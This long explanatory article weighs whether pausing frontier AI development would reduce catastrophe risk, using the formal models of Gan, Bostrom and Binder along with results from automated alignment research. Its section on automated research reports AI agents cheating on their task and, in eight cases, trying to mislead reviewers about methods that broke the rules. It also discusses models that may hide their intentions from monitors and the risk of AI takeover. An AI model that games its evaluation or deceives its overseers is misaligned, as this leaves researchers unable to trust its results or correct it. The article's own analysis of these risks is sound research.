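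Work on other alignment problems is hard to grade at all. One such problem is how to uncover information that a model has but does not reveal. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and others, which argues that automating research on these problems can be dangerous because people may fail to notice the AI's errors. If so, a pause could produce a large body of safety research that looks sound but is partly wrong.

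The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these cases were harmless because the agent only resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. But in eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not. A pause might preserve that advantage for a while by delaying those models.

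### Do the fixes work on stronger models?

Alignment methods developed during a pause have to work on the models that developers build afterwards. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can develop a method on a weaker existing model and try it on a stronger one.

Chen and colleagues did this for all ten failures, using each chosen method to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the one on which Claude had developed it, and the gains persisted. This is good evidence that the methods were not specific to one small model, but the larger models were still far weaker than frontier systems. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Those runs show that the search works on larger models too, but they did not test whether methods transfer from small models to large ones, because the agents developed the methods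 on the large models themselves.

The experiment that most resembles restarting development after a pause used two of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of the company's alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

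This result may be weak evidence about a restart after a long pause. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. The early version had also already received some alignment-relevant training. And the 65 percent comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, so a different kind of test might have given a lower figure.

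More importantly, the study did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers are likely to do a lot of this training after a restart, because it is one of the main ways to make models more capable. A fix made during the pause could therefore lose its effect as soon as ordinary development resumed.

A method might even do harm when developers apply it to a different model. Consistency training, for instance, teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt includes irrelevant pressure or tricks. Some researchers found that it reduced sycophancy and jailbreaks, but Chen and colleagues cite later work showing that it can reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has. If the first models after a restart had worse tendencies than today's, a technique that looked safe throughout the pause could reinforce them.

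*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, another Anthropic study from 2026 (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), addressed the problem of supervising a stronger model more directly. The researchers had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. People would face the same problem when development resumed if new models were more capable than anyone available to check them. The researchers in this experiment could still measure how well the strong model had done, but they might have no reliable way to do that with a superhuman model.

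### How capable should the AI researchers be?

Whoever runs a pause that relies on AI to do the research faces a difficult choice of models, because more capable ones work faster but are also more dangerous to use. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has argued that making this choice well matters more than the length of the pause. He would prefer a one-year pause run by Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety group Redwood Research, to a three-year pause run by the average head of an AI laboratory.

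Kwa expects AI to do most of the safety research. Developers should therefore use the most capable models they can trust, monitor them closely, and apply the results so that they can safely use more capable ones. They might have to exclude their newest model. They might also need to keep improving capabilities and use the new models only for safety research, which would no longer be a pause in the usual sense.

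He illustrates the trade-off with three successive models. Agent-2 makes research 10 times as fast and carries an existential risk of 0.2 percent a year. Agent-3 makes it 20 times as fast at 1 percent a year, and Agent-4 makes it 40 times as fast at 5 percent. To see what these guesses imply, suppose that a restart is certain and would carry a 40 percent risk with no further research. Suppose also that each year of research at normal speed removes a quarter of the remaining risk, and that a year at 10 times the speed counts as ten years. The total risk, during the pause and after it, would be:

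| Model used for research | One-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Agent-3 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Agent-4 | 5.0% | 9.8% |

Agent-3 is the best choice if the pause lasts one year. If it lasts two, Agent-2 has time to do the same amount of research with less danger. A second year with Agent-3 makes things worse, because the first year's research has already removed nearly all the risk of a restart and the model remains dangerous to run. Longer pauses therefore let developers use slower and safer AI, a benefit that Kwa's comparison of managers may obscure.

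The table probably makes fast research look too good. Kwa himself thinks the pace will depend on how well people can understand what the AI has found, and people won't read 40 times as fast just because the model works that fast. Long experiments would also limit the speed.

One person replied to Kwa that AI might become dangerous before it could even double the speed of the relevant research, in which case a pause would have to begin too early for Kwa's plan to help. Kwa answered that models were improving faster at programming and mathematics than at covert sabotage, and that no study had shown misalignment growing predictably with capability. He admitted that the evidence was unclear. He made this argument before OpenAI's agents carried out their attack in the summer of 2026.

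Someone else expected everyone to die as soon as any fixed-length pause ended. On that view, f is close to zero whoever is in charge, and a three-year pause is three times as valuable as a one-year pause only because people live two years longer.

### From benchmark scores to catastrophe risk

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Claude closing 85 percent of the gap on deception benchmarks does not mean that the risk of catastrophe has fallen by 85 percent, or even that the danger from deception has.

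A rough way to connect the two is to write f as a product:

f = s × c × t

How much catastrophe risk alignment research can remove during a pause depends on how much of the risk comes from failures researchers know how to test for, how much of that their methods remove from existing models, and how much of the improvement survives in the models built after a restart. Suppose the methods remove 85 percent of the testable risk from existing models, which generously assumes that benchmark scores translate directly into risk. If testable failures account for 25 percent of the total risk and 50 percent of the improvement survives, the research removes about 11 percent of the total. If testable failures account for 80 percent and 75 percent of the improvement survives, it removes about 51 percent.

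Those two results are close to the figures used earlier, 10 percent for research without a pause and 50 percent for research during one. The same experimental success could therefore mean that a pause adds almost nothing to safety or that it removes half the danger. We can't use Gan's rate of 8.3 percent a month to decide between these possibilities, because it is also an assumption.

Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty during a pause. They can measure a version of c on existing models if they check the benchmarks against how models behave in real use. They can estimate t by applying methods developed on older models to newer ones, then training the newer ones further to see whether the improvement lasts. The value of s is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how much danger comes from failures that nobody has thought to test for.

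## How much could a temporary pause lower the risk?

In Gan's economic model of a frontier laboratory, a one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent, or to 15 percent if the laboratory spends the year mostly on safety. The direction of this effect is much better supported than its size, because Gan assumed the 75 and 40 percent figures, taking them from elsewhere.

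### What waiting has to achieve

In 2021, Damon Binder published a simpler model that shows when waiting is worthwhile. In it, humanity could build a superintelligence at any time. If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, everyone dies. Delay gives researchers time to raise p, the probability that the system is aligned. But it also leaves people exposed to other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which cause extinction at a rate of b a year.

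The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until deployment, multiplied by p. A short delay lowers the first factor at the rate b and raises the second at the rate p′/p, where p′ is the yearly rise in p. Waiting therefore pays as long as

p′/p > b

If the chance of misalignment starts at 40 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of alignment rises from 60 to 64 percent in the first year. That is a proportional gain of nearly 7 percent, so waiting is worthwhile unless the background risk is about that high. Binder's illustrative figure for the background risk is 0.1 percent a year.

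The gain from waiting another year shrinks as the remaining risk falls. If the risk of misalignment falls at a constant rate c, the gain and loss from waiting become equal when that risk reaches b/(b + c), which is about 1 percent with these numbers. Starting from 40 percent, that would take about 37 years, and the chance of a good outcome would rise from 60 to 95 percent. A government that put its annual chance of perishing in a nuclear war at 1 percent would stop waiting when the risk of misalignment reached 9 percent, after about 15 years.

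Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. With the same numbers, delaying for decades would be the better choice, but only if researchers kept removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year without running out of ideas.

Binder's model is a poor fit for a pause in frontier development because of two assumptions, both of which Gan's model changes. The first is that the danger of waiting comes entirely from outside AI, so safety research doesn't reduce it. The second is that superintelligence arrives in a single step, with no dangerous models before it.

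### Hazard during a takeoff

Gan follows a laboratory from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takeoff period lasts 18 months. At any moment during it, the monthly hazard is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

State hazard is a monthly figure that rises with the model's capability. Multiplying step hazard by the pace (units of capability gained per month) gives a monthly figure too. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

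When the takeoff begins, S is zero and the hazard is 0.0047 a month, half from each source. By the end, ordinary safety research has raised S to 1.55, which cuts the hazard to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. But the models have become so much more dangerous that the hazard is still 1.20 a month. At that rate, humans would have about a 70 percent chance of losing control within a month.

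A pause sets the pace to zero, so only state hazard remains while S keeps growing.

### The value of one month

Whether a month's pause is worthwhile depends on three quantities: A, the cumulative hazard still ahead when the pause begins; m, the amount that a month of research adds to S; and w, the monthly hazard of the model in use. Both m and w are the same as in a permanent halt.

A month of research lowers all the hazard in A by a fraction of roughly m, which saves m × A. The month of waiting costs w. The value of the month, in cumulative hazard avoided, is therefore

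v = mA − w

At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 75 percent. As before, w is about 0.0024 and m is 0.0861, or 8.3 percent a month. So

v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117

Each month of the pause lowers cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent less than the month before, because research has by then already reduced both the hazard ahead and the hazard of waiting. Twelve months are equivalent to (1 − e^(−12m))/m = 7.48 months at the initial rate of 0.117 per month. The pause therefore lowers cumulative hazard by 7.48 × 0.117 = 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40 percent.

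The same formula gives 57 percent after six months, the minimum that the 2023 open letter asked for, and 18 percent after two years, if rivals allowed a pause to last that long. The first six months lower the probability by 18 points and the second six by 17, even though the second six remove considerably less hazard. This is because when catastrophe is very likely, even a large cut in cumulative hazard lowers the probability only moderately.

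By the same formula, a month of pause has positive value whenever m is greater than w/A, which is Gan's counterpart to Binder's condition. At the start of the takeoff, w/A is 0.0017, so a month of research needs to remove only about 0.17 percent of later hazard to make up for the danger of waiting. Gan assumes it removes about 50 times as much. A pause would therefore still lower the risk if safety research were far less productive than Gan assumes, at least early on, when the model in use is much less dangerous than the ones to come.

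### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

Gan chose m so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the calculation's result of 40 percent is not evidence for or against a real pause doing as well. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months only lowers m from 0.0861 to 0.0840, because the two percentages almost completely determine its value.

Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published in August 2026. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The group spent most of a week working out how the government could begin with American companies, and came up with four options:

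- A temporary pause, in which companies might spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so they would gain little by passing off capabilities research as safety.
- A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
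- A limit on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1 percent a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would judge the risk.

The proposal for a risk limit imagines, "for the sake of example", assessors who judge that a takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that the limit could reduce this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also admits that takeover is hard to date, since it might be dated from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre or from when more than a billion people are dead.

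Gan applies the 40 percent to a quite different policy, a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff. The AI Futures Project considers a pause a stopgap until better rules are ready. It prefers the risk limit partly because it would slow development most in the late stages, when the danger is greatest and AI can help more with safety research. A risk limit would also give companies a reason to withdraw a model caught misbehaving, or to choose a safer but more expensive design. An early pause does none of this, so 40 percent may well be too optimistic for it.

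In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) acknowledges that applying the 40 percent to a pause is a modelling choice and that this choice makes safety research productive. If the same pause lowered the risk only to 60 percent, m would be about 0.037, less than half of Gan's value.

The scenario also assumes that the pause begins at the Automated Coder milestone, not today. When members of the AI Futures Project wrote the proposal, their median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. In November, the AI Futures Project published a newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

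### What the laboratory does with the year

Once Gan has set the value of m, the model can produce results that nobody assumed in advance. The 40 percent figure is based on the assumption that the laboratory keeps only its usual 5 percent of computing power on safety research during the pause. But the pause also frees the 50 percent that capability research had been using.

If the laboratory moves all of that to safety, the safety share rises elevenfold, to 55 percent. Learning becomes only 0.5 + 0.5 × √11 = 2.16 times as fast, because half of it needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. This raises m to 0.186. A year's pause then lowers cumulative hazard to 0.160 and the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent.

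This result requires development to repeat its old path after the pause, reaching every level of capability exactly a year late. On the same assumption, other uses of the year would leave very different risks:

| Use of a 12-month pause | m | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn nothing | 0 | 76% |
| All computing power serves customers | 0.043 | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent | 0.086 | 40% |
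| Safety research gets 55 percent | 0.186 | 15% |
| Safety research gets everything | 0.236 | 9% |

The first two figures come from applying Gan's formula to cases the paper doesn't calculate. The second case is close to the first option in the AI Futures Project's proposal, and it achieves less than a third of the risk reduction the laboratory could get by moving the freed computing power to safety work.

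A one-year pause with 55 percent of computing power used for safety leaves slightly less risk than a two-year pause with 5 percent, which would leave 18 percent. This supports Kwa's view that managing a pause well can matter more than its length. The share of the restart risk that research removes, f, is 47 percent after a year at the usual safety share and 80 percent after a year at the higher share.

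Customers lose more under the plans that reduce risk more. In the last row of the table, customers receive nothing for a year and better models reach them a year late. Gan calculates that they lose 51 percent of the value of AI services over the first two years, but only 4.7 percent over five years. If the laboratory also put all its spare computing power into safety after the pause, the risk would fall to 2 percent, but customers would get nothing until the takeoff ended in month 30.

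A laboratory might not repeat its old path. If the supply of computing power grew during the pause and the laboratory resumed with its usual share, it would catch up faster and have less time to learn along the way. Putting the freed computing power into safety would then lower the risk by 55 points instead of 60, even with the best starting date.

### How much of the gain needs a pause?

A laboratory could get part of this reduction without delaying any model. Gan considers a laboratory that keeps capability research at full speed and diverts extra computing power from its customers to safety, mostly early in the takeoff. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. A pause should get credit only for what it achieves beyond this. The pause that leaves a 15 percent risk therefore gets credit for lowering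 the risk by a further 36 points, although it also puts far more computing power into safety.

Slowing AI development can lower the risk about as much as pausing it. In one of Gan's comparisons, the laboratory limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, gives safety 25 percent and leaves the rest for customers. This also delays development by a year, and it lowers the risk by 59 points. Under the same conditions, a pause that moves the freed computing power to safety lowers the risk by 55 points. The model is too uncertain for this difference to mean much, but Amodei's preference for slowing development over pausing it does not obviously sacrifice safety.

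### A pause that teaches nothing

If researchers learn nothing and development resumes at its old pace, m is zero and the value of a month is −w, because the pause adds exposure to the current model without making any later model safer. In Gan's scenario, a year of such a pause adds only 0.028 to cumulative hazard, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to just under 76 percent.

That is a small penalty because the model in use at the start is not very dangerous. If its hazard were 0.05 a month, a wasted year would raise the risk to 86 percent. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The simplest way for that to happen is for a dangerous model to stay in use for a year while nobody makes it or its successors safer, even without a secret project or a rush at the end.

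Few people would expect researchers to learn nothing in a year. But someone who thinks we can learn almost nothing from existing models about how superintelligence will fail should expect a result near the top of the table, however much computing power the lab devotes to safety.

### How far can we trust the numbers?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is the only author of both working papers. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and reports having checked all its output. Readers can reproduce the 40 and 15 percent figures with a calculator, so an algebraic mistake in them is unlikely, and the assumptions behind them are a bigger worry.

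Many people would reject the 75 percent. Gan notes that in 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and that AI researchers' median answers in surveys are 5 to 10 percent. In an appendix, Gan reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent and finds that the conditions under which a regulator could promise both a limit on monthly risk and a deadline for development stay the same. The appendix gives no new figures for the effect of a pause.

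The companion paper does say what the lower starting point implies for a pause. Gan assumes there that a year's pause cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion as before, about 63 percent, which takes the risk from 25 to 10 percent. The same arithmetic works for the other cases:

| Risk at full speed | After a year with the usual safety share | After a year with 55 percent on safety |
|---|---|---|
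| 75% | 40% | 15% |
| 25% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

With the usual safety share, the pause lowers the risk by 35 percentage points in the first row and by only 3 in the last. Someone who starts from a 5 percent risk could therefore accept Gan's model and still think a year's delay isn't worth it.

Keeping the proportion fixed is also a guess. A person might put the risk at 5 percent because they expect developers to solve the easier problems without a pause. The remaining problems might then be the hardest, and an extra year could remove much less than 63 percent of the hazard.

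Research may also be less productive than Gan assumes. If a month of research builds only half as much knowledge, a year's pause with the freed computing power going to safety lowers the risk by 35 points, instead of the 55 in the main scenario. If a month builds only a quarter as much, the pause lowers it by 21 points. These figures come from Gan's comparison in which the laboratory resumes with more computing power.

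Knowledge might also fail to carry over to stronger models, just as alignment methods might stop working after a restart. Suppose half of what researchers know at the start of the takeoff no longer applies by the end. If development repeats its old path, an immediate pause would lower the risk by 44 percentage points instead of 60. That is still a large reduction, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe at about 31 percent, twice what it would be if all the knowledge carried over.

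Gan's most doubtful assumption may be that all danger ends with the takeoff. Gan argues that an AI able to outperform top experts could help align its successors if humans still controlled it. In an appendix, Gan tries two alternatives in which the final model stays dangerous but becomes safer as research continues. In one, a quarter of all the hazard comes after the takeoff. In the other, the final model's full state hazard carries over, and by Gan's formulas more than four fifths of the total comes after the takeoff. The pause lowers the risk by 54 and 56 points in these cases, almost the same as the 55 in the main scenario.

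Those tests are milder than they look. Gan rescales the hazards to keep the total risk without a pause at 75 percent, so the tests change when the danger occurs but don't add any. Suppose we instead add the later danger to the original 75 percent. The final model's state hazard is 0.60 a month when the takeoff ends. If it then declines by 8.3 percent a month, it eventually adds about 7 to the cumulative hazard, which makes catastrophe almost certain at full speed. A year's pause lowers the risk to about 95 percent with the usual safety share, or to about 60 percent if the freed computing power goes to safety.

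## Is a pause worth more early or late?

A late pause is worth more if the best safety research needs the dangerous system itself and researchers can study that system without losing control of it. Otherwise an earlier pause is usually better. Two formal models from 2026 give different answers. Bostrom would pause at the very end of development, while Gan's main scenario favours pausing at the start of the takeoff.

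Timing matters because a temporary pause may be possible only once. A laboratory or country that pauses uses up its lead over its rivals. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

### Why Bostrom would wait for the finished system

In Bostrom's model, the pace of safety research depends on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy. Before it is, researchers have only weaker systems to study and don't know which design will matter. They make moderate progress, removing 5 or 10 percent of the remaining risk each year in his scenarios.

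Once the system exists, he expects rapid progress for weeks to months, because researchers can examine the real system in confined conditions, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to speed up their own work. Progress would stay fast for about another year, then slow for several years as researchers run out of tractable problems. After that, fundamental research would continue for a long time, with little improvement from one year to the next.

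Bostrom considers a pause between building the system and deploying it widely. To decide how long it should last, he counts the quality-adjusted life-years of people now alive and gives no weight to future generations. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average without AGI and 1,400 after a successful launch. About 2.5 percent of them die during each year of the pause, and he discounts later life-years by 3 percent a year. Together, the deaths and the discounting reduce the value of a successful launch by about 5.5 percent for each year of delay.

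Waiting is worthwhile only while safety improves fast enough to make up for that loss. The table applies his basic formula to the rates in one of his scenarios, with life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. The stage lengths are illustrative.

| Stage | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Launch once the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 70% | 3% |
| Next year | 25% | 12% |
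| Next 5 years | 5% | 37% |
| Afterwards | 2% | 53% |

The acceptable risk rises because each additional year of waiting does about as much harm as the one before but reduces the risk by less. If the system carried a 5 percent risk when it first became available, the best pause would last 3 months. At 20 percent it would last 13 months, at 50 percent 15 months, and at 80 percent four years and eight months. After these pauses, the risks at launch would still be 4, 12, 28 and 37 percent, respectively.

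Bostrom's fuller model also assumes that people dislike gambling with their lives, an assumption that would lengthen the last of these pauses to about six years. He describes the pauses in his results as lasting "months or a small number of years" when the early gains are large.

The same rates explain why Bostrom would not pause sooner. A year's pause removes about 40 percent of the risk if it comes just after the system appears, but 5 or 10 percent if it comes before the system exists. When he lets the decision-maker speed up development as well as pause, the best plan often does both, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where AGI would normally arrive in five years, one such plan launches it after 1.3 years.

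The best length for a pause depends less than one might expect on the death rate during it. Bostrom considers a case in which the death rate falls as soon as AGI is available, reaching the level he expects after a successful launch. The best pauses become longer, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains still come early and discounting still lowers the value of later benefits. Doubling the death rate shortens the best pauses modestly. He thinks a rise is more likely than a fall, because systems just short of AGI might themselves be dangerous and new medicines would need years of trials.

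Someone who also cared about future generations could reach a very different answer. Bostrom notes that, on that view, even very long delays can be optimal if they lower existential risk. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Why Gan would start at once

Gan asks which start date for a pause gives the lowest chance of catastrophe, and reports the cost to customers separately. In the main scenario, a one-month pause is worth most at the start of the 18-month takeoff. Its value then falls, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good.

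By month 15.9, pausing for another month no longer reduces total hazard, mainly because waiting has become more dangerous. About two thirds of the cumulative hazard is still ahead, so research still has plenty to reduce. But the hazard of the model in use has risen to about 0.08 a month, roughly 35 times its starting level, so a month of waiting adds at least as much hazard as a month of research removes.

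Gan's formulas give these chances of catastrophe for a 12-month pause, compared with 75 percent for no pause:

| Month the pause begins | Safety keeps 5 percent of computing power | Safety gets 55 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 15% |
| 6 | 43% | 19% |
| 12 | 52% | 31% |
| 15 | 67% | 50% |
| 17 | 90% | 81% |

Starting the pause six months late makes the outcome only 3 or 4 percentage points worse, because the early models are not very dangerous and capability rises slowly at first. Starting at month 17 is worse than never pausing, because the laboratory would keep a very dangerous model in use for a year, and a year of research could not make up for that.

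Moving the freed computing power to safety slightly extends the period in which a pause helps, to month 16.7. If all computing power went to customers instead, that period would end at month 14.8.

### When would waiting help in Gan's model?

Gan then looks for conditions that would favour a later start. One is that safety research becomes more productive as models improve, reaching three times its initial productivity by the end of the takeoff. The other is that half of early knowledge no longer applies by then.

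Neither condition matters much alone. With the freed computing power going to safety, the results for a 12-month pause are:

| Research productivity at the end | Knowledge that survives the takeoff | Best start | Reduction if started at once | Reduction at best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
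| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

If all knowledge survives, an immediate pause removes nearly 90 percent of the hazard that follows it. Waiting to pause until research is more productive can therefore add little, and it leaves the early models unprotected. If half the knowledge is lost, an immediate pause removes only about two thirds of the hazard at the end of the takeoff, so more productive research could reduce the hazard further.

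By month 9.2, capability is about 18 percent of the way to the final model. Research is then about 22 percent more productive than at the start, and 57 percent of its findings still apply to the final model, up from 50 percent. A year of research at that point therefore gives the final model nearly 40 percent more protection than a year at the start. Waiting until then has little downside because, in the main scenario, only about 6 percent of the total hazard comes before that date.

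Even so, starting the pause at the best time lowers the risk of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, to 27 percent, and starting immediately lowers it by 44.8 points, to 30 percent. A government that paused nine months too early would give up about 3 points of risk reduction, which is well within the model's uncertainty.

A legal limit on monthly risk could force a pause to start later, when it would reduce risk slightly less. Suppose both conditions hold and regulators cap the hazard at 0.15 a month, including after development resumes. If the pause began before month 13.5, the hazard would exceed the cap later, because too little of the knowledge gained during the pause would still protect the final models. If it began after month 15.8, the laboratory would already have exceeded the cap. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which lowers the risk by 43.2 points. Under a cap of 0.0492,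 the one in Gan's main scenario, no start date for such a pause would keep the hazard within the limit.

### Why do the two models disagree?

Bostrom and Gan's different objectives explain some of their disagreement, mainly about how long a pause should last. Bostrom counts every year of delay as a loss to people now alive, so he wants a short pause, timed for the months when it would be most productive. Gan ranks start dates only by the chance of catastrophe, and starting later does not shorten the delay. Neither objective alone determines whether the most productive months come early or late.

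Whether a pause is worth more early or late depends much more on when safety research is productive. In Bostrom's scenarios, it becomes roughly 11 to 23 times as productive when the finished system appears. In Gan's most favourable case for waiting, productivity only triples, and it does so gradually. Gan also assumes fast progress from the start, with the usual safety effort removing about 64 percent of later hazard in a year. That is close to the 70 percent annual rate that Bostrom assumes only for the burst of progress when the finished system appears.

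The recommendations may therefore be closer than "early" and "late" suggest. Gan's takeoff starts only at the Automated Coder milestone, so someone could follow Gan's advice and still let development continue until then. The model doesn't show whether an earlier pause would be better still.

Bostrom's and Gan's assumptions about the danger of waiting are harder to reconcile. In Bostrom's basic model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so researchers can keep the finished system confined indefinitely without risking a takeover. Gan assumes the current AI model stays in use and can cause a catastrophe at any time. If holding Bostrom's system were as dangerous as using Gan's final AI model, the three-month burst alone would carry almost an 80 percent chance of catastrophe.

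A confined system should be much less dangerous than one that serves millions of customers, but it would still have to be very safe for Bostrom's plan to work. A month of the burst removes about a tenth of the launch risk. If that risk is 20 percent, the month lowers it by about 2 percentage points, so waiting does more harm than good if the chance of losing control during that month is above about 2 percent. Researchers would also be raising the system's capabilities and using it to do research, which would presumably make it harder to confine.

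### The "surgical" pause

Scott Alexander drew a similar distinction in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post on the pause debate. A simple pause stops development for a set period without waiting for a particular moment, while a "surgical" pause is timed for when models are most useful to study. Bostrom's plan is a surgical pause set as late as possible.

Waiting to pause is attractive if a pause can happen only once, but people may not recognise the right moment. In Gan's scenario, development takes 12 months to cover the first 29 percent of the distance to the final model, but only about three months to cover the last half. Officials who watched the first year and expected the same pace would greatly overestimate how much time they had left.

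Pausing too late raises the risk of catastrophe more than pausing too early by the same amount lowers it. Suppose a government aims to pause at month 15 and redirect the freed computing power to safety. If it pauses on time, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. If it pauses two months early, the chance is 36 percent, and if it pauses two months late, 81 percent. If the two errors are equally likely, the average is 58 percent, so uncertainty about the date adds 8 percentage points.

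Pausing early makes sense under Gan's assumptions, but under Bostrom's it could waste most of the pause, because a year spent before the burst achieves perhaps a quarter as much as a year during and after it. A government that didn't know which model was right would have to weigh the risk of wasting a pause against the risk of starting one too late to be safe. Starting too late seems worse, since people might be able to arrange another pause but could not undo a loss of control. This favours pausing while people can still control the best models with some confidence, even if researchers would learn more from later models.

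Bostrom extends his model so that safety tests help decide when to launch. Such tests could also help decide when to start a pause, but only if someone runs them before the dangerous system exists.

### Which models would a permanent halt leave in use?

If a pause is permanent, it makes little sense to delay it until alignment research would be more productive, because there will be no later models for that research to make safer. The timing still matters because it determines which models people will live with permanently.

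In Gan's model, halting early is better if risk is the only consideration. If safety research continues at its usual rate throughout the halt, stopping at the start of the takeoff leaves a total chance of catastrophe of about 3 percent, including the danger before the halt. The total is about 30 percent for a halt at month 12 and about 61 percent for one at month 15. These figures extend Gan's formulas far beyond the takeoff they describe, but it is clear enough that a later halt is riskier, because a more capable model is more dangerous to keep.

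If the pause came later, AI would be more capable, which may make it more dangerous but also much more useful. Bostrom thinks that AI short of AGI might help produce effective treatments for ageing, so pausing a few years later could leave people with far better medicine. Whether that would be worth the extra danger depends on how much safer researchers could make the models by then.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A could lead to a late halt of this kind. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the plan would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, at the level where AI outperforms top human experts, and the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs, and a citizens' dividend would distribute the proceeds of AI. People could live with those systems for decades.

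Plan A would stop at the same capability as the final model in Gan's takeoff. That is the most dangerous place to stop if a laboratory gets there in 18 months, but a slower approach would leave more time to make the model safe. At Gan's usual rate of progress, researchers would need about seven years to make the final model as safe to operate as the first model was at the start of the takeoff. Plan A allows ten years, which would be enough if research stayed equally productive throughout and its results still applied to the final model.

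## Does the restart bring dangers of its own, and what should come before it?

Restarting AI development after a pause can be more dangerous than never pausing, mainly because chips and training methods may improve during the pause and laboratories could then use all the improvements at once. Whether this makes catastrophe more likely depends on how danger changes with the speed of progress, which nobody has measured. A permanent halt avoids this problem.

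A pause stops laboratories from training more capable models, but chip factories may keep running and researchers may keep finding more efficient methods. People call this build-up an overhang. Bostrom lists a large overhang among the ways a pause could go wrong, because AI might advance explosively once the pause ended, and people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, which no government could control. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project similarly warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

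### Catching up after a year

To isolate the effect of an overhang, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing during or after the pause. A laboratory stops for 12 months at the start of the 18-month takeoff. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the laboratory restarts with four times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so at first the laboratory advances twice as fast as it would have without the pause. This advantage shrinks as the laboratory catches up. It reaches the final model only 5.2 months late, still advancing about 1.35 times as fast as it would have at that level without the pause.

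Waiting adds 12 months of state hazard from the first model, or 0.028. But after the restart, the laboratory spends less time with each of the more dangerous models that follow, which saves 0.201. Step hazard doesn't change, because the laboratory takes the same steps. The change in cumulative hazard is therefore

0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173

and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 70.3 percent, or by 4.7 points. The overhang is entirely responsible for this improvement. If computing power had stood still, the same pause would have raised the risk to just under 76 percent.

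By Gan's formulas, however, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. By that month, the hazard of the model in use is about nine times its starting level, so a year of waiting adds as much hazard as the faster development afterwards avoids.

The size of the overhang is uncertain. The six-month doubling time matches the growth in computing power used for training since the early 2010s, but developers bought many of the chips behind that growth to build their next model. A pause would remove that reason to buy more, although companies would still need chips to serve customers.

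### Is it safer to go faster?

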